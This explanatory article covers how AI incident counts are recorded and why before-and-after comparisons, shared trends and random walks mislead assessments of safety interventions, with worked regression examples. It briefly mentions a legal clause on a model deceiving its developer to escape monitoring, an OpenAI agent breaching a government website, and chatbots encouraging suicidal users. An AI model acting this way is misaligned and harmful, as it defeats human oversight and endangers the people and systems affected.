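# Shared time trends and the effect of AI safety interventions on incident counts

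## AI incidents, safety interventions and the question of cause

An AI incident is a recorded event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Examples can include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, or a scammer using a cloned voice to frighten a parent into paying a ransom. Several organisations collect reports of such events, and their totals have climbed steeply in recent years. Over the same period, legislatures, online platforms and AI developers have adopted interventions, which are changes introduced on a specific date to reduce incidents, such as a law, a platform rule, a model safeguard or a pause in a service. Judging whether an intervention worked requires determining whether it changed the number of incidents or whether the number would have changed in the same way without it.

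Comparing incident counts before and after a safety measure does not show whether the measure caused the change. AI use, press attention, the number of safety measures and the number of recorded incidents have all grown together, so a measure adopted in this period was likely to be followed by more recorded incidents whether or not it helped. The count can also fall for reasons unrelated to the measure, for instance when reporters lose interest in a kind of harm that continues as before.

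### What counts as an incident

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main definitions of an AI incident and found that the organisations that record incidents disagree on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly have done so.

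Legal definitions are narrower. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most capable models, covers "critical safety incidents". Most of these involve injury or catastrophe, but one clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition.

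Whether an event counts as an incident depends on the definition used. In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. The AIID lists this as an incident. If nobody was hurt, it is a hazard under the OECD's definition and not a serious incident under the EU's.

What counts as one incident also varies. The AIID counted the wrongful banning of more than 8,000 Discord users by an automated moderation system as one incident, and did the same for a scam network spread over 15,500 web domains. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count repeats of one failure as one incident or many. An incident count is therefore the number of incidents that a source records in a period under its own rules, and it can differ widely from the number that occurred.

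### Where the counts come from

McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a counterpart to the accident databases of commercial aviation, because AI developers were repeating one another's mistakes without a shared record of them. Members of the public submit links to news stories and other documents, and all reports on one event share an incident number. When the database opened, Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

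The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects and classifies news reports automatically, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, check the classifications against the individual articles, and merge events that appear to be duplicates. The OECD has used this procedure since November 2024 and is reclassifying older entries to match.

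Mandatory reports come from the companies that operate the systems. Every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads in California must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and its vehicles' mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues treat these filings as a rare benchmark because they record both the harm and the amount of driving. The US federal road-safety regulator also publishes crash reports under its Standing General Order. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses these reports to compare automated driving systems with human drivers.

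Outside transport, few rules require AI incidents to be reported. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive. For most kinds of AI harm, the public count is therefore a count of events that reached the news.

### The totals so far

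The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, put growth at 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. None of these totals is final. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) reported 346 incidents for 2025, based on the database as it stood in January 2026, 16 fewer than the AI Index later gave. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing.

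There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. The nearest substitute is the number of new entries, which the editor of the AI Incident Database publishes every three months. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 for November 2025 to January 2026, and in the next two instalments 109 for February to April and 148 for May to July. On 21 September the newest entry on the database's home page was number 1697, 79 above the last one in the May to July instalment.

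| Source | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 2024 | 233 | Incidents for the year |
| AIID | 2025 | 362 | Incidents for the year |
| AIID | November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | New entries, whenever the event happened |
| AIID | February to April 2026 | 109 | New entries, whenever the event happened |
| AIID | May to July 2026 | 148 | New entries, whenever the event happened |
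| AIM | Start of 2026 | 435 | Highest monthly count |
| AIM | Recent months, as of the 2026 AI Index | Above 300 | Average monthly count |
| AIM | All dates to November 2026 | About 18,935 | Incidents and hazards together |

Adding up the quarterly figures does not give a total for 2026, because they group incidents by the date an editor entered them. The May to July batch, for example, includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021.

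AIM's monthly figures need similar care, because the OECD's description of its method gives around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another, or roughly 300 and 900 a month. The cumulative figure of 18,935 comes from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, where the OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though they seem to attract more attention. Both can be true if news about AI has grown faster than news about its failures.

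### Three factors behind every count

Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both identify the same three quantities mixed together in a raw count. Written as a product, they give an identity, true by definition:

recorded incidents = exposure × harmful events per unit of exposure × share recorded

An incident count depends on three factors. The first is exposure, the amount of AI use that could produce incidents, such as miles driven or conversations held. The second is the danger of each mile or conversation, and the third is the fraction of harmful events that are recorded in the source. An intervention usually aims at the second factor, but all three can change from month to month.

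Because the factors multiply, growth in some can hide a real improvement in another. If a safeguard halves the harm per conversation in a year when the number of conversations triples, the incident count rises by half. If growing press interest also doubles the share of incidents recorded, the count triples instead, and the safeguard appears to have failed.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about their suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. Exposure tripled, while harm per conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33, or to about 0.56 of its earlier level. They found 2 matching entries in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of entries is the product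 of exposure, harm per conversation and the share of harms recorded, so a sixfold rise means the share recorded grew about 3.6 times (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). Half of the 12 entries were safety tests or general warnings. If only the six about individual people are counted, the number of entries tripled and the share recorded grew about 1.8 times. On either count, entries rose steeply while the estimated harm per conversation fell.

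The estimate is uncertain. The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's own scoring of its models on difficult self-harm conversations. From those scores, Mengesha and colleagues inferred that undesired replies dropped from about 60% to 20% in August 2025 and to 8% in October. They then applied those rates, and OpenAI's figure for how many users have such conversations, to every other company's chatbots. After allowing for rough margins of error, they estimated a 58.6% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 9.8% probability that both rose. The remainder could not be classified.

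The identity also applies separately to each kind of incident, so the total is a sum of many different products. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the AIID's entries, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp increase since 2022. The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* separates AIM's data into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share of coverage while others come and go or decline. A safeguard for suicidal chatbot users might succeed completely and still barely change a total made up largely of deepfakes.

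### What interventions change

Model safeguards act most directly on harm per unit of exposure. Examples include OpenAI's changes to its default model in August and October 2025, which have the advantage of known dates. Platform rules, such as a social network's ban on advertisements with cloned celebrities, can also lower harm per unit of exposure, and they can reduce exposure itself if fewer people see the material.

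Pausing an AI service lowers incident counts by reducing exposure. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended Hellobike's robotaxi service after one of its vehicles struck two pedestrians in December 2025. The suspension prevents collisions by keeping the robotaxis off the road, so a lack of collisions during it doesn't show whether the vehicles have become safer per mile.

The effect of laws is the hardest to infer from incident counts, because many laws require incidents to be reported. According to an entry in the OECD's monitor, the Australian government announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June 2026. The regulator is to enforce standards and require rapid reporting of incidents. The standards should lower the count, but the reporting duty should raise it, at least where the reports become public, so the net effect could be an increase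 or a decrease.

Companies can change the share of incidents that is recorded without any new law. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected model behaviour and began rolling out a new process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The company had earlier planned to collect several cases before publishing them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It now intends to publish sooner, even before it has fully fixed the problem. More disclosures from OpenAI after that date would therefore be weak evidence that its models had got worse.

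### Counterfactuals, confounders, autocorrelation and trends

An invented city with robotaxis can illustrate the four statistical terms needed to state the problem exactly. The city records 40 collisions a month and then caps the robotaxis' speed. A year later, it records 50 a month.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the intervention. If fleet growth alone would have brought the city to 60 collisions a month, the cap prevented 10. If the figure would have been 45, the city has 5 more than it would have had without the cap. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every claim about the cap's effect depends on an estimate of it.

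A confounder is something that affects both the intervention and the incident count and so distorts the apparent link between them. Suppose a pedestrian's death led the council to adopt the cap and also led local reporters to look for minor collisions they used to ignore. Recorded collisions would then rise after the cap because of the extra reporting, and the rise would be wrongly attributed to the cap.

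Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. A software fault that takes three months to repair might produce monthly incident counts of 40, 41, 58, 57, 59 and 42. The three high months share one cause, so an analyst who treats them as three independent pieces of evidence will be too confident in the result. A monthly series of incidents can therefore contain far less information than its length suggests.

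A trend is a sustained movement over time, such as a monthly count of car collisions that goes 100, 110, 120, 130. If the number of AI laws in force across the country goes 4, 5, 6, 7 over the same four months, the two series have a shared trend, because collisions rise each time the number of laws rises. This would be true even if none of the laws dealt with cars.

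## How a shared trend produces a correlation without a cause

In the example of collisions and laws, both series rose by a fixed amount every month, so their correlation was exactly 1. Real monthly counts also jump up and down for reasons specific to each series. These jumps weaken the correlation without removing it, and a short calculation shows how much remains.

### Two noisy straight lines

Suppose a city records AI incidents and library loans every month for T months, and nothing connects the two. Each series follows a deterministic trend, which is a fixed function of time, here a straight line. Incidents grow by b per month and loans by d per month. Random noise with variance s² pushes incidents above or below their line, and separate noise with variance r² does the same to loans.

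The correlation between two series is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For the city it follows in three steps:

1. The month numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to T have a variance of V = (T² − 1)/12.
2. The straight line gives incidents a variance of b²V and the noise adds s², for a total of b²V + s². The total for loans is d²V + r².
3. The two lines move together, which produces a covariance of bdV. The noise in one series has no relation to the noise in the other, so it adds roughly nothing.

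The correlation is therefore approximately

bdV / √((b²V + s²)(d²V + r²))

No term in this formula represents an effect of one series on the other. The sign of the correlation depends only on the slopes. It is positive if both series rise or both fall, and negative if one rises while the other falls.

Suppose both series grow by 0.5 a month for 48 months, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the month numbers, V, is 2,303/12, or about 191.9. The trend contributes a variance of 0.25 × 191.9 ≈ 48 to each series and the noise contributes 25, so the correlation is 48/73, or about 0.66. The usual significance test treats the 48 months as independent observations. On that assumption, unrelated series would produce a correlation this strong less than once in a million tries.

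A longer record strengthens the false correlation. V grows with the square of T while the variance of the noise stays the same, so the trend eventually accounts for nearly all the variation in both series. With the same slopes and noise, the correlation is about 0.11 after 12 months, 0.32 after 24, 0.88 after 96 and 0.98 after 240. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, proves that the correlation between two series with linear trends approaches +1 or −1 as the record lengthens, however their noise is related.

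A shared trend can hide a real relation as well as create a false one. Suppose the second series is the number of safety inspections, and months with unusually many inspections tend to have unusually few incidents, so that the noise in the two series has a correlation of −0.5. The covariance falls from 48 to 35.5, but the overall correlation is still +0.49. An analyst who looked only at that figure would conclude that inspections and incidents rise and fall together.

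The trends don't need to be straight or have the same shape to produce a correlation. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that linear, quadratic and exponential series all appear correlated over short periods. For example, the numbers 1 to 48 and their squares have a correlation of about 0.97. The paper proposes judging a correlation partly by how complicated the two series are, since two irregular series are much less likely to match by chance than two smooth ones. Annual totals of AI incidents are closer to the smooth kind.

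### Random walks

In a random walk, each month's value is the previous month's value plus a random shock. Every shock permanently shifts the series, which has no fixed trend line to return to. Statisticians call the resulting long-run movement a stochastic trend. Incident counts would behave this way if each new AI product or change in newsroom habits permanently raised or lowered the monthly count by a few incidents.

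A random walk has no fixed slope, so the formula for straight lines does not apply to it. Two independent random walks often have a large correlation, but it is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average over many pairs is zero.

*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) was the first close study of the problem. Yule's main example compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate. Both fell from 1866 to 1911, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual test, the odds against this happening by chance were many millions to one. Yule dismissed as nonsense the idea that the progress of science explained both declines. He was also dissatisfied with the common explanation that both series depended on time, because he did not regard time itself as a cause. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear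 in a much longer record, and that the usual test therefore greatly underestimated how often such flukes occur.

He checked this by hand. He put 300 numbered cardboard discs in a bag and drew ten, returning each before the next draw. The running total of the draws gave him a random walk of ten steps. He then made a second walk in the same way and calculated the correlation between the two. Over 600 such pairs, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.51. For pairs of series that each contain ten independent numbers, the theoretical figure is 0.32.

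The wider spread comes from the running total. Each value includes every earlier draw, so neighbouring values are close together. A walk that starts above its own average must later fall below it, so it tends to slope downwards, while one that starts below its average tends to slope upwards. Any two sloping series correlate for the same reason two straight lines do.

Yule found a stronger effect in series whose changes also persist, so that fast growth in one month tends to continue into the next. The spread of a new technology often follows this pattern. More than a third of the correlations between unrelated series of this kind were above 0.9 or below −0.9, and 58% were above 0.8 or below −0.8. Values near zero, the true correlation, were among the least common.

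Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because a random walk looks much the same at every scale. A chart of 5,000 steps, shrunk to the width of a chart of 50, shows similar swings, so two long walks are as likely to drift together as two short ones. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) cites an earlier result that the standard deviation of the correlation settles at about 0.49 for long random walks. For 5,000 independent observations, it would be about 0.014.

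Other measures of correlation fail in the same way. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, studied Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which use only the order of the values. The spread of the coefficients was somewhat smaller, with standard deviations of 0.47 for Spearman's and 0.33 for Kendall's, but it did not shrink towards zero as the walks got longer. In a long enough record, the usual tests for both coefficients almost always reject independence. Zhu and Xie simulated distance correlation, which can also detect curved relationships, and found an average of about 0.5 between independent walks at every length from 50 steps to 5,000.

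An ordinary permutation test doesn't rule out a correlation produced by drift. The test shuffles the months of one series many times and checks whether the real order gives an unusually high correlation. Shuffling destroys the drift that produced the correlation, so the real order looks exceptional even when the two series are unrelated.

### False positives that multiply with more data

Analysts usually estimate the effect of a measure with a regression and test it with a t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. They commonly call an effect significant if the t-statistic is above 2 or below −2, because unrelated series should produce a value that far from zero only about one time in 20.

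Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. About three-quarters of the regressions showed a statistically significant relationship, even though the walks were unrelated. The average size of the t-statistic was 4.5, when it should have been 0.8. They calculated that an analyst would have to require a t-statistic of 11.2 instead of 2 to keep false positives at the intended 5%.

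In a second simulation, they tried to explain one random walk with up to five unrelated ones. The test wrongly indicated a relationship in 76% of runs with one explanatory series, 93% with three and 96% with five. On average, the five series together appeared to explain 59% of the variation. An analyst who adds data-centre construction, research papers and venture funding to a regression of AI incidents on AI laws may therefore make a false finding more likely if all of these series drift.

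The simulations did produce a warning sign, a low Durbin–Watson statistic. This statistic measures how closely each of a regression's errors resembles the one before it. It is about 2 when there is no resemblance and close to 0 when the resemblance is strong. In the simulations with one random walk as the explanatory variable, it averaged 0.32. Granger and Newbold concluded that a regression with a very low Durbin–Watson value is misspecified, however well it fits.

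Phillips (1985), in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, supplied the mathematical explanation. He proved that the t-statistic for independent random walks does not settle down as the sample grows. It keeps getting larger. With one explanatory series, the t-statistic is

correlation × √(T − 2) / √(1 − correlation²)

For independent observations, the correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, which cancels the growth of √(T − 2) and keeps the t-statistic in its usual range. The correlation between two random walks doesn't shrink, so the t-statistic grows with the number of observations. A correlation of 0.49 gives a t-statistic of 3.9 with 50 observations, 7.9 with 200 and 12.5 with 500.

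*Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009) reports a simulation in which the share of false positives rose from 68% with 50 observations to 76% with 100, 83% with 200 and 90% with 500. The figure for 50 observations is a little below Granger and Newbold's, which came from only 100 runs. The paper also covers straight-line trends, for which the t-statistic grows even faster, in proportion to T to the power of 3/2. In the example of incidents and library loans, doubling the record from 48 months to 96 raises the t-statistic from about 5.9 to 18.4.

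### Comparing the periods before and after a measure

Many claims about safety measures are based on comparing the average incident count before a measure with the average afterwards, without a regression. A trend distorts this comparison too, by an amount that is easy to calculate.

Suppose monthly incident counts follow a straight line, and an analyst compares the average for the k months before a measure with the average for the k months after it. Each month in the later period comes k months after its counterpart, so the two averages differ by k times the slope even if the measure had no effect.

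In the city with a slope of 0.5, a comparison of 12 months with 12 months shows an increase of 6 incidents a month. The noise gives this difference a standard error of about 2, so an analyst would call the increase significant. Comparing two years with two years doubles the false increase to 12. Comparing three months with three months cuts it to 1.5 but raises the standard error to about 4, which is too large for an analyst to detect most real effects.

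The AI Incident Database's total grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025, so percentage growth is the more realistic case. Suppose that growth would have continued at that rate and that a measure prevented 30% of incidents from 1 January 2026. The annual count would have risen from 362 in 2025 to 561 without the measure, but to 393 with it. The measure would have prevented 168 incidents, and the count would still have risen by about 9%, because 1.55 × 0.70 = 1.085. At this rate of growth, a measure has to prevent more than 35% of incidents for the annual count to fall.

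A falling trend causes the opposite error. If reporters lose interest in one kind of AI harm and recorded incidents of it fall by 30% a year, any measure adopted during the decline will appear to have prevented 30% of them, and even one that made matters worse could look successful.

| True effect of the measure | Count a year later if the trend is +55% | Count a year later if there is no trend | Count a year later if the trend is −30% |
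|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents 30% of incidents | +9% | −30% | −51% |
| No effect | +55% | 0% | −30% |
| Causes 20% more incidents | +86% | +20% | −16% |

This error would have been easy to make with real data such as Yule's death rates. Almost any reform adopted at the start of 1889 would have seemed to save lives, because only one of the previous 23 years had a death rate below the average for the whole period, and only five of the next 23 had one above it.

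### Running totals of safety policies

A common way to measure AI regulation is to count all the policies adopted so far. This total tends to rise over time because governments add policies much more often than they repeal them. It will therefore correlate with anything else that is growing, including the number of incidents.

The running total of policies keeps rising even when governments adopt fewer each year. Suppose they adopt 10 policies in the first year, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, while annual incidents rise from 100 to 150, 200, 250 and 300. The running total is then 10, 18, 24, 28 and 30, and its correlation with incidents is +0.97. The correlation between incidents and the number of new policies each year is −1. The same policies therefore appear to go with more incidents or fewer, depending on whether the analyst uses the running total or the yearly count. Neither correlation is evidence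 of what the policies did, because both result from series that moved steadily in one direction for five years.

Yule also used running totals to make random walks from random numbers. A running total of policies would form a smooth, steadily rising line even if the policies were adopted at random intervals.

### Confounding and false significance

A shared trend can mislead in two ways that call for different solutions. The two series may have a common cause, which biases the estimated effect, or they may have drifted in the same direction by chance, in which case the estimate is only imprecise but the test makes it look certain.

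AI adoption is a likely confounder, meaning a common cause of both incidents and safety interventions. As more people use AI systems, more of them come to harm, and lawmakers have more reason to act. Capability may be another confounder. A more powerful model can do new kinds of damage, so its developer may add new safeguards at release. Press attention is a third, because it raises the share of incidents that reach the databases and also puts pressure on governments and companies to respond.

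Suppose that every additional million users brings 3 more incidents a month and leads lawmakers to adopt one more policy, and that each policy prevents 2 incidents a month. Each new policy then coincides with 1 more incident a month, so a useful policy appears harmful. If the analyst doubles the length of the record, the estimate will get closer to +1, even though the true effect is −2. The correlation would appear again if history were repeated, because it is not due to chance.

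When two independent random walks correlate by chance, a second run could easily produce a correlation of the opposite sign. Averaged over many runs, the estimated effect of one walk on the other is zero, which is correct. But the standard error is too small, by a factor of 5.6 in Granger and Newbold's first simulation.

Two straight-line trends may have a shared cause or separate ones. If AI adoption drives both, it is a confounder. If the causes are separate, the only coincidence is that the trends point in the same direction, which has about a one-in-two chance of happening. The test overstates the evidence because it treats 48 months of that one coincidence as 48 independent pieces of evidence.

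Philosophers have argued over whether such coincidences need an explanation. Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause holds that if two things are correlated, one causes the other or both have a common cause. Elliott Sober offered the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain as a counterexample, since both have risen without any causal connection. As Johansen recounts, the economist Kevin Hoover replied that the two are not truly correlated. The coefficient calculated from the records can be high, but when both series have trends, it does not measure any stable relation between them. Johansen agrees, and recommends using separate terms for the coefficient calculated from a sample and the correlation in the process that produced the sample.

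Phillips later took a more favourable view of these regressions. According to Ventosa-Santaulària, he argued that one trending series can validly describe the path of another even if they are independent, just as a curve drawn through the points would. This argument supports using the regression to describe the past, but it gives no reason to expect that changing one series would change the other, as a claim about a safety measure requires.

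AI incident counts are subject to both problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. Correcting the standard error gives a suitably wide margin of error, but the estimate is still biased if the analyst ignores the growth in AI use. Adding accurate figures on AI use may remove much of that bias, but the test can still give false positives if the part of the incident count that AI use does not explain continues to drift.

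## Adding a trend term and removing a trend

An analyst can separate a measure's effect from a trend by estimating both in one regression. The trend term is a function of time, and including it avoids counting growth already under way before the measure as part of the measure's effect. Public health researchers call this design an interrupted time series. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) lists new vaccines, cycle-helmet laws and traffic speed zones among its uses.

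### Building the regression

Suppose a database records 10, 12, 14, 16, 14, 16, 18 and 20 incidents in eight successive quarters, and a safety measure takes effect at the start of the fifth. The average is 13 before the measure and 17 after it, so a before-and-after comparison shows an increase of 4. But the count was already rising by 2 a quarter before the measure, and if that trend had continued, the fifth quarter would have had 18 incidents instead of 14.

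Let D be 0 in the first four quarters and 1 in the last four, and let E(Y) stand for the expected count. The simplest regression is

E(Y) = a + cD

Fitting the model by ordinary least squares gives a = 13 and c = +4, the same result as the before–after comparison. The model implies that, without the measure, the database would have recorded 13 incidents a quarter for another year.

Numbering the quarters t = 1 to 8 and adding a trend term gives

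E(Y) = a + bt + cD

Now a = 8, b = 2 and c = −4, and the regression fits all eight counts exactly. The counterfactual is the same line without the step, which gives 18, 20, 22 and 24 incidents. These total 84, against the 68 recorded, so the measure prevented 16.

Some measures work gradually, as when users slowly move to a safer version of a product. A fourth term allows for this:

E(Y) = a + bt + cD + d(t − T₀)D

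T₀ is the quarter in which the measure starts, here 5. The coefficients have these meanings:

- a is the level of the original line at time zero.
- b is the trend, the change per quarter before the measure.
- c is the step, the gap between the new line and the old one at T₀.
- d is the change of slope, the amount by which that gap changes each quarter afterwards.

In the example, d is 0, because the count rises by 2 a quarter both before and after the measure. If the last four counts had been 14, 15, 16 and 17, the step would still be −4, but d would be −1. The measure would have prevented 4 incidents in the fifth quarter and 7 in the eighth.

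The last term has to count time from the start of the measure. Lopez Bernal and colleagues originally printed it as d × t × D, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected it in a corrigendum because the error could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. In the uncorrected formula, c is the gap between the two lines at time zero, before the record begins. The counts 14, 15, 16 and 17 then produce a step of +1 instead of −4, so a measure that cut incidents at once would appear to have raised them.

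A linear trend term can adjust for gradual changes in AI adoption or press attention without data on either. Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues (2023), in *In praise of Prais‐Winsten*, explain that confounders usually show up as a trend in the outcome, so analysts often model the trend instead of the confounders themselves. This fails when a confounder changes suddenly at the same time as the measure. For example, if a newspaper opens an AI desk in the fifth quarter, c will include the effect of its extra stories.

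Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise analysts to decide, before looking at the outcome, whether they expect a step, a change of slope or both, and whether the effect should start late. An analyst who tries several shapes and keeps the best-fitting one is more likely to mistake a random fluctuation for an effect.

### Detrending the counts and the intervention

Detrending means subtracting an estimated trend from a series before analysing it. If the analyst detrends both the counts and D, the coefficient on D is the same as with a trend term, by the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the name refers to papers by Frisch and Waugh in 1933 and Lovell in 1963. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result to Yule in 1907, 19 years before his paper on nonsense correlations.

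For the eight quarters, the procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the counts and keep the residuals, the differences between the counts and the line.
2. Fit a straight line to D and keep those residuals too.
3. Regress the residuals of the counts on the residuals of D.

| Quarter | Count | Count without the measure | Detrended count | Detrended D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −0.67 | 0.17 |
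| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 1.62 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 14 | 18 | −1.62 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | −0.86 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 18 | 22 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 20 | 24 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

Apart from rounding, every detrended count is −4 times the detrended D beside it, so the last regression returns −4.

The intervention has to be detrended along with the counts, even though this seems odd for a law that is either in force or not. Detrending only the counts gives the wrong answer. The detrended counts average +0.48 before the measure and −0.48 after it, so regressing them on the original D gives about −0.95. The line in the first step is fitted to all eight counts, including the four after the drop, so its slope is 1.24 instead of 2, and subtracting it removes most of the effect. Detrending the counts alone always shrinks a step at the midpoint to about a quarter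 of its size.

As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out, the analyst has to detrend the explanatory variable but can leave the outcome as it is. Regressing the original counts on the detrended D also gives −4.

The theorem covers any set of control variables, including seasonal terms and curves. *Rethinking Climate Econometrics* (2025) uses it to remove a large number of trend controls from both the outcome and the explanatory variables, which greatly reduces the computation. Whenever controls are removed this way, the standard errors must be corrected for the degrees of freedom those controls used. With noisy counts, the final regression in the example estimates one coefficient from eight observations and so appears to have seven degrees of freedom, but the detrending has used two of them, leaving five. An analyst who forgets this will report a standard error about 15% too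 small.

The theorem is algebraic and holds for any eight numbers, so the match between the two methods is not evidence that the trend was a straight line. Subtracting a line removes only the part of the counts that a line can fit, which is not the same as holding AI adoption constant.

### The precision a trend term costs

A variable D that steps from 0 to 1 halfway through a record closely resembles a linear time trend t. Over eight quarters, their correlation r is 0.87, so the trend accounts for 76% of the variation in D and leaves 24% for estimating the effect.

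If the noise stays the same, adding the trend term multiplies the standard error of the step by 1/√(1 − r²). This factor is 2.05 here and approaches 2 in longer records. For the city in the previous section, with 48 months of data and a noise standard deviation of 5, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.9 incidents a month. Precision improves with the square root of the record's length, so an analyst would need about four times as many months to make up the loss.

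If there is no trend, adding the term reduces precision without any benefit, but leaving it out when there is a trend gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, as with the +4 in the example.

When a measure starts at the midpoint of the series, adding a change-of-slope term makes the estimated step only slightly less certain. It adds more uncertainty to the estimated effect in later periods, because the analyst must extend the old trend line further and allow for error in its slope. In the eight-quarter design, the standard error of the effect in the eighth quarter is 1.8 times that in the fifth.

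Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated records of 10 to 100 periods to find how large an effect had to be for an analyst to detect it reliably. The effect had to be larger when the record was shorter, when autocorrelation was stronger, and when the intervention came before or after the midpoint. Recent AI safety interventions have short records, with almost all of the data coming from before the intervention.

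### Percentage growth and exposure

Incident counts cannot fall below zero, and they tend to grow by a percentage more than by a fixed number. The count version of the regression therefore models the logarithm of the expected count:

log E(Y) = a + bt + cD + log(exposure)

This form suits the three-factor identity for incident counts because logarithms turn a product into a sum. The term log(exposure), called an offset, accounts for AI use. The trend term bt has to account for any steady drift in harm per use and in recording, and c captures a sudden change in either.

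The coefficients now correspond to percentage changes. The expected count per unit of exposure changes by a factor of e^b each quarter, and the measure multiplies it by e^c. A growth rate of 55% a year, as in the AI Incident Database from 2024 to 2025, is 11.6% a quarter, or b = 0.11.

When fitted to the eight quarters without an offset, the model gives growth of 14.3% a quarter and c = −0.27, a 23.5% reduction in incidents. This implies that 89 incidents would have occurred over the last four quarters without the measure, so the measure prevented 21. The estimate from the straight line was 16.

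The answer changes again if the analyst fits the trend to the first four quarters only and forecasts the rest. The forecast is 97 incidents, so the measure prevented 29. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis of Count Data with Nuisance Interruptions* (Stockton, Kahn and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches. Fitting the whole series gives more stable estimates but requires the analyst to specify the shape of the effect. Forecasting avoids that choice and suits measures that come late in the record or take time to work.

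Exposure data can show the measure's effect without the analyst having to guess the shape of the trend. Suppose the incidents involve a chatbot whose users held 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 million conversations in the eight quarters. There was exactly one incident per million conversations before the measure, and 68 incidents in 84 million afterwards, or 0.81 per million, so the measure cut the rate by 19%. Exposure figures this good are rare for AI outside transport.

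An offset has a fixed coefficient of 1, so the model assumes that doubling the number of conversations doubles the expected number of incidents. With an offset, the model also estimates the intervention's effect on incidents per conversation instead of total incidents. Stockton and colleagues require that the intervention leave the other variables in the regression unaffected, but interventions often change exposure. If a platform rule works by driving away risky users, an analysis with an offset omits the reduction in incidents that comes from having fewer conversations. In a complete suspension, like that of Zhuzhou's robotaxis, exposure is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

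### Straight lines fitted to exponential growth

Suppose there is no measure and incidents grow by 20% a quarter: 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, 24.9, 29.9, 35.8. An analyst who believes a law took effect in the fifth quarter fits the straight-line regression with a step and a change of slope. The count rises by about 2.4 a quarter in the first half and 5.0 in the second, so the estimated change of slope is +2.6 incidents a quarter, with a t-statistic of about 8. The analyst concludes that the law made incidents accelerate, but the slope rose only because a constant 20% growth rate adds more incidents each quarter as the count gets larger.

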